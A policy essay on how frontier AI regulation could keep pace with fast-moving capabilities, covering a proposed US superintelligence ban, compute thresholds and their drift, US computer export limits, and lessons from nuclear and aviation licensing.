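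The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on other advanced AI systems. The House bill covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already released. After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*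 (2026) reports.

A pause solves part of the problem of slow rulemaking, because no new American model can make the rules outdated while officials write them. But the pause also limits their evidence to existing models and whatever foreign developers choose to reveal. Taken literally, the ban on modifying covered systems would also stop safety experiments, since researchers often test a model by retraining it and seeing what changes.

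The condition for ending the pause is also risky because the pause continues if nobody acts. A department is rarely "fully staffed", and a senator who wanted the halt to continue could hold up its appointments. Sanders's earlier draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) was open-ended in the same way. It would have stopped the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

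The department would also have to interpret a broad definition. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The Standard describes the House bill's test as surpassing people in most fields, which is much narrower.

Both versions of the bill were in committee in November. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to push for frontier safety laws, and reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist. President Trump has ruled out mandatory licensing by executive order, so any of these bills would probably need a different president or enough votes to override a veto.

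### A few companies and a few chips

Supporters of central control can answer Hayek that an AI authority would have far fewer things to watch than a Soviet planner, who dealt with thousands of factories and millions of goods. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. They think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but that finding one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. They would allow unmonitored clusters up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and a developer with a cluster that size would need about two years to reach the banned level of training.

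Dean Ball, a policy researcher who draws on Hayek, accepts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the small number of firms makes frontier development "relatively legible to the law". But he doubts that a single government agency could adapt to it quickly enough. He notes that developers now alter their models almost weekly, so he would supervise whole companies instead of individual models. He proposes that the government authorise several private overseers with different methods. Developers could choose to join one, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

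Ball's plan would let the government compare overseers, which it could not do with a single licensing body. But joining would be voluntary, so the plan could not restrain a developer that preferred to risk lawsuits. Overseers might also compete for developers by requiring little of them, a danger Ball recognises and tries to guard against.

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), the physicist Steven Koonin disputes that the inputs are easy to watch. He argues that the knowledge is published, that anyone can rent the chips, and that training a model with 70 billion weights in the cloud looks the same as forecasting the weather. The weather comparison is weaker than it sounds. By a common rule of thumb, training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which would occupy 1,600 H100 chips for more than six weeks at the speeds Scher and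 colleagues assume. A cloud company would know it had a customer that large, even if it couldn't tell what the chips were doing. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, would make use of this through a separate licence for large data centres, whose holders would have to track their hardware and identify their customers.

Koonin's argument is stronger for governments that own their data centres and want to conceal a project, because there the cloud company has no reason to report anything. He is probably also right that a safety test before release cannot cover every way people might use a model. A central body could count chips fairly well, at least while frontier training needs so many of them. It would find it much harder to work out how dangerous a given amount of training had become, or what the public was losing under the cap, and it needs to know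 both to decide when to change the cap.

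## How fast does a fixed rule for frontier AI go out of date?

How often a regulator would have to change a cap, or any other numerical rule, depends on how fast the technology moves, how often officials review the rule, and how long a change takes once a review begins. Together these give a rough upper limit on how outdated the rule can get.

### The worst case

Suppose officials choose a number to suit the AI models of the day, and the quantity it refers to doubles every d months. They start a review every T months. Each review leads to a new number based on the evidence available when the review began, and that number takes effect after a revision lag of L months.

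On its first day in force, the new number therefore rests on evidence that is already L months old. It stays in force until the next review produces a replacement. That review starts T months after the first and also takes L months, so the evidence is T + L months old by the time the number changes. Meanwhile the quantity has doubled (T + L)/d times, which means it has grown by a factor of:

2^((T + L)/d)

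If officials review the rule every two years and need a year to change it, the evidence behind it can be 36 months old. With a doubling time of four months, the quantity can double nine times in that period, growing 512-fold. If they review the rule every quarter and need only a month to change it, the evidence is never more than four months old, and the quantity has at most doubled.

The same formula gives the longest review cycle that keeps growth within a chosen factor F:

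T = d × log₂(F) − L

The table works this out for a doubling time of four months, rounding down to whole months.

| Most growth the regulator will accept | Longest cycle if the lag is 1 month | If the lag is 6 months | If the lag is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | Impossible | Impossible |
| 4-fold | 7 months | 2 months | Impossible |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7 months | 1 month |

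The impossible cases arise because a long lag alone uses up the whole allowance. With a one-year lag, the quantity grows eightfold before the new number takes effect, however often the rule is reviewed. A two-year lag, which would be fairly ordinary for an American regulation, means 64-fold growth. At OSHA's average of seven years, the formula gives a factor of about two million, which is mostly a sign that the trend shouldn't be extrapolated that far.

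Officials can improve on the worst case by gathering new evidence during the review or by setting the number for a future level. With a two-year cycle, a one-year lag and a doubling time of four months, the quantity will be 8 times today's level when the new number takes effect and 512 times when it expires. If officials set the number at 64 times today's level, it will start out eight times too high and end up eight times too low. But this depends on forecasting the doubling time correctly. If the doubling time turns out to be seven months, the same number will start out about 19 times too high and still be nearly two times too high when it expires. A threshold that rises automatically depends on the same kind of forecast.

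### How fast frontier AI is moving

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and about every 196 days since 2019. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. Four months is therefore a reasonable but uncertain estimate of the doubling time.

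Training compute has grown more slowly than task lengths have recently. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that it has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, doubling about every six months.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth with two-year reviews and a one-year lag | Growth with quarterly reviews and a one-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length, METR's trend since 2024 | 89 days | About 5,100-fold | 2.6-fold |
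| Task length at 80 percent success, UK AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | About 380-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Task length, METR's trend since 2019 | 196 days | About 48-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Training computation since 2010, Heim and Koessler | 6 months | 64-fold | 1.6-fold |

The choice of trend changes the answer by a factor of a hundred on the slow schedule but hardly matters on the fast one. Nobody knows how fast AI will progress, and that uncertainty matters much less for a regulator that can act quickly.

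These factors measure growth in the quantity a rule uses, not in the danger. If models can do one-hour tasks when officials write a rule, 512-fold growth means they can do tasks of about 13 working weeks by the time officials replace it, but that wouldn't make them 512 times as dangerous. Some very long tasks are harmless, and some dangerous ones are short, such as correcting a mistake in someone's plan for growing a pathogen. METR's tasks have clear goals and scorable results, whereas a real attack involves people who notice and respond. METR also considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours because its current set has too few tasks that long. A regulator who wrote task length into a rule would need harder tests well before models reached 13 weeks.

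The formula does not apply to broad duties, such as protecting model weights from theft, because they contain no number that could go out of date.

### What happens to a threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips.

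Negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, three years ago. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since then, as the estimate in MIRI's draft treaty implies, the computation needed for a given capability has fallen 27-fold. Matching a model that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would now take about 3.7 × 10^23, far below the threshold.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined language models released between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, the reduction could therefore be anywhere from 6-fold to nearly 150-fold.

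Growing training budgets, by contrast, push models over the EU's threshold. A developer that trained with 10^24 operations in December 2023 and then kept up with the fourfold yearly trend would have crossed it after about 20 months. The developer would then have the same EU duties as the leading developers of 2023, even if experience had by then shown that models of that size did little harm.

So the threshold can miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones at the same time, and changing the number can't fix both problems. To keep covering models as capable as those it covered in 2023, the threshold would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23. To cover only models as close to the frontier as before, it would have to rise 64-fold to 6.4 × 10^26, which is more than 1,700 times the lower figure. The Commission, which can amend the threshold, would have to decide what it is for before choosing a new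 number.

Heim and Koessler list further reasons to move a threshold. Officials might raise it after learning that the models it covers pose limited risks, or because cheaper computation has brought smaller companies within its scope. The number and skill of people who want to misuse AI also matter, as does society's ability to cope with attacks and failures. None of these factors has a regular doubling time, so a formula based on computation alone would not account for them.

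They still think training computation is the best measure for deciding which models to look at first. It is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without learning the developer's secrets. It also rises with the cost of training, so a rule based on it spares small developers. But it is a crude guide to risk, so they recommend using it only as an initial filter, to decide who must notify the regulator and examine a model more closely. The results of that examination would determine most of the safeguards.

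This limits the damage when the threshold is too low, because the developer of a harmless model has to test it but can avoid most of the other burdens. It helps much less when the threshold is too high, because a dangerous model below the threshold never gets the closer examination that would reveal the danger.

### When the measure itself fails

LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, calls the general problem "governance misspecification". A legal rule often uses something easy to measure as a proxy for what lawmakers care about. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a useful proxy for safe driving, although some people drive safely above it and others dangerously below it. Problems arise when technology changes the relationship between the proxy and the purpose.

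One of its examples is a 1992 American law on home music copying. Congress expected people to buy digital tape recorders and required makers of digital copying equipment to pay royalties. But the law's definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When an early MP3 player appeared, a court found that the law didn't cover it because the player copied music only from hard drives. Changing the royalty rate would not have helped, since the player fell outside the law. The court acknowledged that its reading would gut the law, which was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it.

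A threshold for training computation could fail in the same way, because developers can make a model more capable without a larger training run. One method is to use more computation when the model answers (inference compute). In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs a test of visual puzzles, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 percent. With 172 times as much computation per puzzle, none of which counted as training, it scored 88 percent.

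Developers can also improve the software around a model by giving it tools, having it check its own work, or dividing a job among many copies. Together with extra training after the main run, such improvements can have the same effect as 5 to 20 times more training computation, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, which could be above the EU's threshold even though the computation used to train the model was well below it.

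Deciding which operations to count has also become harder. The AI Act's preamble says the total should include fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued instead for counting only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of data. They pointed out that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much computation as pre-training, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model, and that recounting every time another company adapted a model would be impractical. Their advice was sensible for the models of the time but soon went out of date. When xAI presented its Grok 4 model in July 2025, its chart showed reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers, using about as much computation as pre-training.

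The drift formula does not account for this kind of failure because it assumes that officials are measuring the right thing and need only update the number. If more and more capability comes from inference and software, a regulator could review its training threshold every quarter and still miss models it should cover.

### The American limits on computer exports

From the early 1990s, the United States restricted exports of fast computers using a speed limit that it repeatedly had to raise. It was concerned that other governments might use the computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export computers above the limit. The early limits came from the legal definition of a supercomputer. From 1996 the limits depended on the destination, and the table shows those for the group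 that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Date | Limit above which an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
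| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), officials were already negotiating for a limit of 2,000 MTOPS when they published the increase to 1,500. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that presidents revised the limits seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising them nearly a thousandfold. On average, the limits doubled about every ten months, much more slowly than AI task length has grown recently.

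The government managed this pace partly because it promised in July 1999 to review the limits every six months, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). The agency could also skip notice and comment and issue final rules immediately because export controls involve military and foreign affairs, an advantage an ordinary AI regulator would lack.

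Congress slowed down part of the process. After 1996 exporters themselves had to judge whether a buyer was military, and in 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence, according to LegiStorm's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Congress responded by requiring exporters to give advance notice of sales to the countries of concern, even for computers that no longer needed a licence. The requirement at first covered computers rated from 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS (Federal Register, 1998). The Departments of Defense, Energy and State each had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the threshold for these notices only by sending Congress a report and then waiting 180 days.

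The two limits soon diverged. In August 2000, the president raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but exporters still had to give notice of anything above 12,500. The notice level did not rise to 28,000 until 26 February 2001, six months later. By then the government had already raised the licence limit to 85,000, and Congress had cut the wait to 60 days. The Federal Register (2001) lists 20 March as the date for raising the notice level to 85,000, 22 days after it reached 28,000. For a technology that doubles every four months, a wait of 180 days would multiply the drift by about 2.8, and one of 60 days by about 1.4.

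Officials tried to set limits based on forecasts, with mixed results. In August 2000 they expected computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, and set the limit slightly higher. In December 2001, the president's report justified raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. The new limit took effect on 3 March 2002 (Federal Register, 2002). When GAO checked with the companies in May, only one was making such a server. The forecast had come from the industry that asked for the increase, and the Commerce Department hadn't done its own formal study of foreign supply.

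The reviews also focused far more on which computers were on sale than on how buyers might use them. The law required each report to cover all military uses of computers at the new level. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August 2000 report mentioned 22 uses, although a government-sponsored study had identified 172. Frequent reviews kept the limit in line with the computers on sale, but officials learned little from them about whether the new limit was safe.

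By then the measure itself was failing. An advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had linked ordinary computers into clusters with a combined speed of about 70,000 MTOPS, more than twice the limit that the president set for single machines the following year. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure. But officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that a cluster was harder to run than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that clusters didn't match stand-alone machines. LawAI therefore probably overstates the problem when it argues that anyone with enough cheap computers could easily exceed any limit.

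The government nevertheless kept the measure until April 2006, almost seven years after the committee's report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes how the change came about. The Defense and Energy Departments assessed the alternatives in 2004. In April 2005, the United States proposed a new limit to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, and the group agreed to it that December. The United States issued its own rule four months later, after another report to Congress.

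The new measure counts only high-precision calculations, in trillions per second. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector computers, which apply one operation to many numbers at once and suit some weapons work, and by 0.3 for other computers. A vector computer therefore reaches the limit of 0.75 at about 0.83 trillion calculations per second, and other computers reach it at 2.5 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected licence applications for these computers to fall by about 90 percent, or six fewer in six months, which implies that exporters had been filing only about seven in that time.

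While making this change, officials found an old limit of 500 MTOPS in a rule about notifying Congress of sales to countries that supported terrorism. They had "repeatedly overlooked" it while raising the other limits, and by 2006 no computer that slow still needed a national security licence. An AI law that repeats 10^25 in several places would make the same mistake more likely.

The export limits fit the usual American pattern of many fixes and few changes of approach. Officials were slow to change approach because they lacked a good alternative and the United States wanted its partners to agree. The alternatives that experts had suggested since 1999 were hard to define or would have required more secret data from manufacturers. Notice and comment can't explain the delay, because the agency didn't have to use it.

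The Commerce Department updated a more recent rule much faster. In October 2022, it restricted exports to China of advanced chips for training AI, using limits on both a chip's processing speed and how quickly it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then made versions of its best chips for the Chinese market that exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023, the department dropped the limit on data exchange, added a measure of processing speed relative to chip size, and put the new rule into effect less than a week after announcing it, according to LawAI. The change in measures took a year instead of seven, but the department was responding to particular products from a well-known company and could act without waiting for 39 other countries. A gradual shift from training to inference would be harder to spot, because no single product would mark when the old measure stopped working.

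## How have nuclear and aviation licensing handled new designs and new knowledge?

Computers outgrew the American export limits within months. Reactors and airliners stay in service for decades, so their regulators have had far more time to adjust. They have usually licensed a new kind of machine by changing the requirements for one applicant. Changing the general rules has taken them much longer, and in several cases came only after people had died or a president had set a deadline.

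### Reactor rules for water-cooled plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. All the commercial reactors now running there are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. The main licensing rules, Part 50, date from 1956 and require one permit to build a plant and another to run it. Part 52, which the NRC added in 1989, lets a company get both together, or have a design certified before anyone orders it. *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (National Academies, 2023) explains that the detailed requirements under both parts suit light-water reactors and may make no sense for other kinds.

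A company with a reactor that is not water-cooled has to ask for exemptions. TerraPower is planning a plant in Wyoming cooled by liquid sodium, and its *Regulatory Exemptions* (2024) lists four requests. One concerns an analysis of emergency cooling that the company could not perform because the criteria apply only to water-cooled reactors. An applicant must show that an exemption is lawful, poses no undue risk and does not harm national security. The applicant must also point to a special circumstance, such as being able to achieve the rule's purpose in another way.

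TerraPower's request about fuel shows how this works. A plant does not need alarms for an accidental chain reaction if it meets a list of conditions, one of which caps the uranium-235 in its fresh fuel at 5 percent. TerraPower wanted to use fuel with just under 20 percent. The same list limits k-effective, the ratio of neutrons produced to neutrons lost. A chain reaction dies out when this ratio is below 1, and the operator has to show with 95 percent confidence that fresh fuel in storage would not exceed 0.95 even if water flooded the racks. TerraPower argued that its fuel would stay within this limit and that the 5 percent cap was therefore unnecessary.

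TerraPower can make this argument because physicists can calculate k-effective and agree on what it means. The 5 percent cap is a proxy for danger, much like a threshold for training computation, but AI has no equivalent of k-effective. A developer seeking an exemption from a computation threshold would have to rely on tests of its model, which may miss an ability that nobody thought to look for.

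Exemptions also can't add requirements that a new design needs, because they only remove those that don't fit it. Sodium reacts with air and water, and many earlier sodium reactors have had leaks and fires. The NRC's staff have to raise dangers like these themselves when they review the application. They finished their safety review of the Wyoming plant in December 2025, about 20 months after TerraPower applied, so the process need not be very slow.

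Certification can take longer. Although NuScale Power's small reactor is cooled by water, it still needed a list of exemptions. *Technical Overview of Recent Developments in Small Modular Reactors* (2025) reports that the company applied in 2017, won approval in 2020 and received its certification in 2023. By then it had already asked the NRC to approve a more powerful version, which the agency did in 2025. The National Academies warn that certification tends to freeze a design at an early stage. Builders at the Vogtle plant in Georgia found during construction that the design needed significant changes, which contributed to the plant's long delays and high cost. A six-year certification would be useless to an AI developer, which would have stopped selling the model long before receiving the certificate.

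### Changing a plant that already has a licence

Operators can make some changes without asking the NRC. Under the federal regulations (eCFR), they need a licence amendment if a change affects the technical specifications in the licence, or if it would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident they have already analysed. The NRC introduced the "minimal increase" test in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999). Before then, an operator needed approval for any change that might increase the probability of an accident even slightly.

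A similar rule would suit AI developers, who adjust their models far more often than operators adjust their reactors. But a reactor operator starts from a safety report that sets out the possible accidents and how the plant would respond to each. AI developers have no agreed list of accidents, let alone their frequencies, so each would largely decide for itself what counted as minimal.

The backfit rule covers the opposite case, in which the NRC wants an existing plant to meet a new requirement. The agency generally has to show, in a documented analysis, that the change would substantially increase safety or security and that the benefit justifies the cost. According to the NRC's guidelines, backfits are a normal part of regulation, and the formal review makes them orderly and predictable. A federal court threw out an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it left unclear whether the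 NRC could consider cost when deciding how much protection was adequate. Under the replacement rule, the agency can't consider cost in that decision, and it can impose whatever adequate protection requires.

The Fukushima meltdowns in March 2011 tested the arrangement. A year later, the NRC ordered American plants to obtain portable pumps and generators in case a disaster cut off both normal and backup power. It treated this equipment as necessary for adequate protection, so it didn't have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. The agency's staff also wanted filters on the emergency vents of some older reactors to trap radioactive material. Their own figures did not show that the filters were worth the money, and the commissioners eventually dropped the idea.

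The NRC took one year to issue direct orders to plants on portable equipment and eight years, until 2019, to put those orders into a general rule. An AI regulator with a similar power to issue orders could act much faster than it could through rulemaking.

A frontier AI licensing body would have less use for a backfit rule, which protects licensed plants from changing demands. Nuclear operators have good reason to want that protection because they spend billions on a plant and expect to run it for 60 years or more. A frontier model earns most of its money within a year or two, and its developer will soon have to build another one. But nobody can backfit a model whose weights are already public.

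### Part 53 and the 2025 executive order

Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, according to the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Of the reactors authorised since then, only the two new ones at Vogtle have entered commercial operation. With so few plants to license after 1978, the NRC could handle the occasional unusual design through exemptions and had little reason to replace its Part 50 rules.

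In January 2019, Congress passed a law requiring the NRC to create a framework for any type of reactor by the end of 2027. The NRC first aimed to finish by October 2024 and then by July 2025. It published a proposal in October 2024 and adopted the final rule, Part 53, in March 2026, which the NRC (2026) noted was almost two years ahead of the legal deadline. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, more than seven years after Congress asked for it. OSHA takes about as long, on average, to issue a safety standard.

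Under Part 53, developers no longer need exemptions from requirements meant for light-water reactors. They analyse what could go wrong with their own design, estimate the risks and show that the plant would meet performance-based safety criteria. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* warns that the extra freedom brings more analysis. Some developers consider this too much work for a very small reactor. One of them, Oklo, had earlier rejected a similar method as too complicated and submitted a simpler analysis. The NRC ended its review because Oklo had not adequately answered its questions.

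Companies that already run reactors had adapted to the prescriptive rules and, according to the National Academies, were wary of sweeping changes. The NRC avoided a conflict with them by making Part 53 optional. This is a practical way to introduce a new approach when some companies are still satisfied with the old rules, but it leaves the regulator with three sets of licensing rules to maintain.

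In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to put more weight on efficiency. The act also cut licensing fees and offered prizes for new technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). President Trump went much further with his executive order of 23 May 2025, which required the NRC to propose a wholesale revision of its regulations within nine months and finish it within 18, by 23 November 2026. The new rules were to give the agency at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an old one could keep running. Caps on the NRC's hourly fees would enforce these limits, according to the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The NRC gets more than 90 percent of its budget from fees, so it has a strong reason to finish on time.

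The NRC has completed parts of this work, but in August it expected to post the largest rule only in December.

| American nuclear measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Part 53, the optional framework for any type of reactor | In force since 29 April |
| Use of test data from military and Energy Department reactors | Proposed in April, final in October |
| Faster hearings when opponents contest a licence | Proposed in March, final in November, applies to cases announced from 3 December |
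| Narrower role for the independent safety committee | Issued in November, due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections |
| Main rewrite of reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed in July, final version expected in December |

In March, NRC officials said they were on target to meet the November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The proposed version of the main rewrite was then due in April but came out in July, at more than 550 pages. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported that the final version was expected in December, after the November deadline.

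The NRC still finished the smaller rules very quickly by American standards. The rule on test data took about six months from proposal to completion and drew 136 separate comments. The rule on hearings took eight months, and National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the agency dropped two of its own proposals, including a limit on who could represent opponents. Even with notice and comment, the agency was able to revise its rules within a year once the president had made that a priority.

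Speed has strained the staff who judge the applications. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) found that the NRC was already struggling to hire and keep licensing staff, and it has since lost more. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most experienced and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Part 53 depends on staff who can tell a good risk analysis from a bad one, so losing them matters more than it did under the old prescriptive rules.

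Some of the changes would also give the NRC fewer occasions to learn, because a company could go for decades without having to apply again. The July proposal would double the length of a licence renewal from 20 years to 40 and remove the expiry dates from permits for reactor sites. It would also extend licences for factory-built reactors from a maximum of 15 years to 40 (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026).

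The NRC is also limiting its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that has reviewed reactor safety since the 1950s. The committee could recommend that the agency start work on a rule and expect an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the NRC's new rule would end this power and the review of the agency's safety research that the committee does every three years. The NRC is becoming quicker to act on companies' requests while closing one way for outside experts to ask for stricter rules.

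### Britain's short conditions and long reviews

Britain relies much less on detailed rules. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches the same 36 conditions to every nuclear site licence. Most are short, and many require the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for something, such as maintenance or emergencies. The operator writes the arrangements, and the ONR inspects them and can demand better ones. These are largely what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based rules.

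A British operator also has to write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that its plant is safe enough. One licence condition requires it to review this case periodically, in practice with a major review every ten years. The operator compares the plant with modern standards, identifies where it falls short and makes all the improvements that are reasonably practicable. An American operator, by contrast, can often rely on the standards that applied when it got its licence.

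The ONR can also add or vary a licence condition without a new act of Parliament. Its predecessors used this power around 2000 to add a condition about organisational change, because they worried that nuclear companies were cutting too many experienced staff.

A reactor at Hunterston in Scotland shows how a safety limit can change under this system. The safety case from its operator, EDF, allowed up to 350 cracks in the graphite bricks of the core. Inspections in 2018 found more. EDF kept the reactor shut while it prepared a new case for up to 700 cracks, and restarted it in August 2020 with the ONR's permission to run for about six months. The change took more than two years but needed no new regulation.

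EDF could make that case because graphite cracks slowly, and its engineers could count the cracks and model their effects in an earthquake. Ten-yearly reviews work for a similar reason, since an old reactor changes little between them. If AI capabilities kept doubling every four months, they would double 30 times in ten years. A licensing body for frontier AI could adopt Britain's broad conditions much more easily than its ten-year timetable.

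Decisions can be slow under broad conditions too. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the economist John Fingleton chaired for the British government, concluded in 2025 that the country's nuclear regulation had become too complex and too risk-averse. Inspectors can ask for more evidence under a short condition as easily as under a long rule, and a short condition may make it harder for operators to know when they have done enough.

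### Aircraft types and special conditions

Aviation regulators approve a design once and then check that each aircraft matches it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate once the manufacturer has shown that its design meets the safety standards. These are usually the standards in force on the day the manufacturer applied, and for a large airliner they stay fixed for five years. If certification takes longer, the manufacturer may have to meet some newer standards. Fixing the standards gives engineers a stable target, but the first aircraft can enter service under standards that are several years old.

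When a design has a novel feature that the standards don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for that design, which have to provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. For example, the company magniX wanted to certify electric aircraft engines in 2019, when the engine rules were written for engines that burned fuel. The FAA proposed special conditions in November 2020 and issued them in September 2021, without having to rewrite the rules for all engines first. It drew partly on a standard that an industry committee had already written.

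But special conditions reflect what officials know when they write them. In 2007, the FAA issued special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, a type of battery new to large airliners. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed within ten days, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. The FAA grounded the aircraft and approved a stronger battery installation three months later. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, later found that Boeing had not tested for the worst effects of a short circuit inside one cell and that the FAA had not noticed the omission.

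An AI regulator could write special conditions for a model that works in an unfamiliar way, such as one that keeps learning after release. But ten months of drafting, which is short for an aircraft engine, could take up much of the model's commercial life. The FAA also had a specific part to examine, whereas a new training method may affect everything a model does, so officials could not easily limit the conditions to what had changed.

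### Old assumptions in the Boeing 737 MAX

Manufacturers often modify a certified aircraft instead of designing a new one. Under the FAA's changed-product rule, which dates from 2000, the modified version is supposed to meet the latest standards. But the manufacturer can keep to older standards, a practice called grandfathering, if the change is not significant, if it doesn't affect a particular part of the aircraft, or if meeting the new standard would add little safety or be impractical.

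Without grandfathering, every improvement would mean certifying the whole aircraft again, so manufacturers would make fewer improvements and airlines would keep flying the older version. Decades of safe flying are also evidence that a design is safe. However, grandfathering gives manufacturers a reason to present a new aircraft as a small change to an old one.

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. In 2017 it certified the 737 MAX as an amendment to the same type certificate. The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the sensor failed on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in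 total.

Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and respond as pilots of earlier 737s would if the tail's trim motor ran out of control. The NTSB found in September 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with all the warnings that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. The cockpit made matters worse because the MAX kept the older 737 style of alerts, which the FAA allowed after accepting that meeting parts of a newer standard would be impractical. More modern airliners have a central display that ranks faults and helps pilots decide what to do first.

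Boeing also had a commercial reason to stress how little had changed. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737.

Grandfathering was only part of the cause. Boeing made MCAS, a new system on the airliner, more powerful during development without fully explaining the change to the FAA. Applying the latest standards more strictly might not have exposed that. But an international panel that reviewed the certification for the FAA reported in October 2019 that officials had focused too much on separate changes and too little on how they worked together. It wanted them to assess each change in the context of the whole aircraft.

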